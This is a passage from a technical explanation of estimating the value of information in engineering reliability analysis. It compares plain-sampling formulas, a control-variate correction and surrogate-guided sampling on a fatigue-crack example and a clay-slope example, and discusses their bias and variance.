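For the 90%/10% test of the machine part, both formulas give 5.4. Suppose an analyst simulates 100 tests and 22 come out positive instead of the expected 18. A positive result saves 30, so formula A gives 0.22 × 30 = 6.6, which is too high. Formula B gives 10 − (0.22 × 20 + 0.78 × 1.22), or about 4.65, which is too low but closer to 5.4. If a repair costs 40 instead of 20, formula A is more accurate, with a standard deviation about a quarter of formula B's.

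Friedli and colleagues show that formula A is formula B with a correction that statisticians call a control variate. The analyst already knows the expected cost of a₀ today, which is 10. In the simulated tests, the average cost of a₀ is 0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 1.22, or about 11.95, which reveals that the sample contains too many positive results. Formula A adds the whole difference of 1.95 to the estimate from formula B, and the best estimate adds only a share α of it:

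α = Cov(h₁, h₂) / Var(h₁)

where h₁ is the expected cost of a₀ after a result and h₂ the lowest expected cost after the same result. Here α is 0.385, and 4.65 + 0.385 × 1.95 gives 5.4, the exact value. The correction is perfect only because the test has two possible results. For a measurement on a continuous scale it removes part of the error.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate α from the simulated results, and applying it to those same results introduces a bias. The analyst can avoid this bias by splitting the results in two, estimating α from each half and applying it to the other.

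### Steering the simulated results

If only a few results would change the decision, most simulated results contribute nothing to formula A. It is more efficient to simulate results in proportion to their probability times the saving they bring, then weight them to correct for this. For the 90%/10% test, only a positive result brings a saving. An analyst who simulates only positive results and gives each the weight 0.18 gets 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 with no random error.

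This requires knowing the savings the analyst is trying to find, so Friedli and colleagues approximate them with a surrogate. They use the first 30 of 100 simulated results to fit a Gaussian process to the logarithm of the probability of failure after the measurement. The surrogate shows roughly which results would lead to a repair, and they draw the other 70 mostly from those. An error in the surrogate makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the final calculation uses the actual probabilities of failure.

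They tested the methods on the fatigue crack, with one measurement after 100,000 cycles. When repair costs 100,000, a tenth of the cost of failure, the owner repairs only if the measurement raises the probability of failure above 10 per cent, which seldom happens. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of 100 estimates, each from 100 simulated measurements.

| Method | Repair costs 10,000: mean | Standard deviation | Repair costs 100,000: mean | Standard deviation |
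|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A, plain sampling | 5,523 | 2,722 | 952 | 1,821 |
| Formula B, plain sampling | 5,913 | 377 | 1,309 | 1,726 |
| Control variate, same results used twice | 5,700 | 438 | 541 | 684 |
| Control variate, results split in two | 5,793 | 551 | 939 | 1,427 |
| Formula A, surrogate-guided | 5,643 | 670 | 974 | 188 |
| Surrogate-guided, formula chosen by α | 5,822 | 217 | 1,008 | 275 |

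At the higher repair cost, a single estimate from plain sampling is too noisy to be useful, because its standard deviation is nearly twice the value it estimates. The control variate with reused results has a lower standard deviation, 684, but its mean is only about half the true value. Splitting the results removes this bias but raises the standard deviation to 1,427. The split version would need about 27 times as many simulated measurements to match the surrogate-guided method's standard deviation of 275.

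The guided version of formula A has an even smaller standard deviation at the higher repair cost, 188, but at the lower one it is three times as noisy as the method in the last row. That method uses the first 30 results to estimate α, then applies formula A if α is at least 0.5 and formula B otherwise. An analyst rarely knows beforehand which formula suits the problem, so a method that does well at both repair costs is safer.

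Steering helped much less in the other engineering example, a clay slope that fails with probability 0.146. The analyst measures the soil's strength at a depth of 2 m. When stabilising the slope costs 900,000, the measurement is worth about 1,100, and steering reduced the standard deviation to 632, from 919 with the split control variate. When stabilising costs 200,000, the measurement is worth about 80,000, and steering increased the standard deviation from 4,764 to 6,820.

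The surrogate approximated the savings more easily for the crack than for the soil, because the initial crack size explains 98 per cent of the variation in the measurement, and Friedli and colleagues steered only that input. Soil strength depends mainly on two inputs, and they suspect that interactions with the remaining inputs made the approximation harder.

Formula B failed badly on the slope at the higher cost. Its standard deviation was 26,392 for a value of about 1,100, because it subtracts two numbers close to 146,000 and the noise is much larger than their difference. Even with surrogate guidance, its average over 100 repeats was −1,489, though a VoI cannot be negative. Friedli and colleagues list several engineering studies that rely on formula B alone, and recommend the split control variate as the default.

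These comparisons count simulated measurements, not model runs. For each of the 100 measurements, Friedli and colleagues drew 8,000 samples from the posterior to find the probability of failure, and used an additional method for rare events when that probability was below 5 per cent. The 8,000 samples alone require 800,000 failure calculations for one estimate of the VoI. These are quick for the crack, which has a formula, but would take more than nine days with a model that needs a second per run.

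They treat the resulting probabilities as exact to study the outer average alone, and they remark that noise in the probabilities would increase the variance without causing bias. The noise does cause bias, because it does not average out after the choice of action, for the reason Oakley and colleagues gave for nested simulation. Suppose a measurement puts the probability of failure at exactly 10 per cent, where repairing and doing nothing both have an expected cost of 100,000. With 8,000 samples, the estimated cost of doing nothing has a standard error of about 3,400, and the lower of the two estimated costs is about 1,300 too low on average. Few measurements fall so close to the tie, so the effect on these results is probably small. By the reasoning Giles and Goda use for the corrections, the overall bias is inversely proportional to the number of posterior samples, so cutting the 8,000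 to 80 to suit a slow model would make it roughly 100 times as large.
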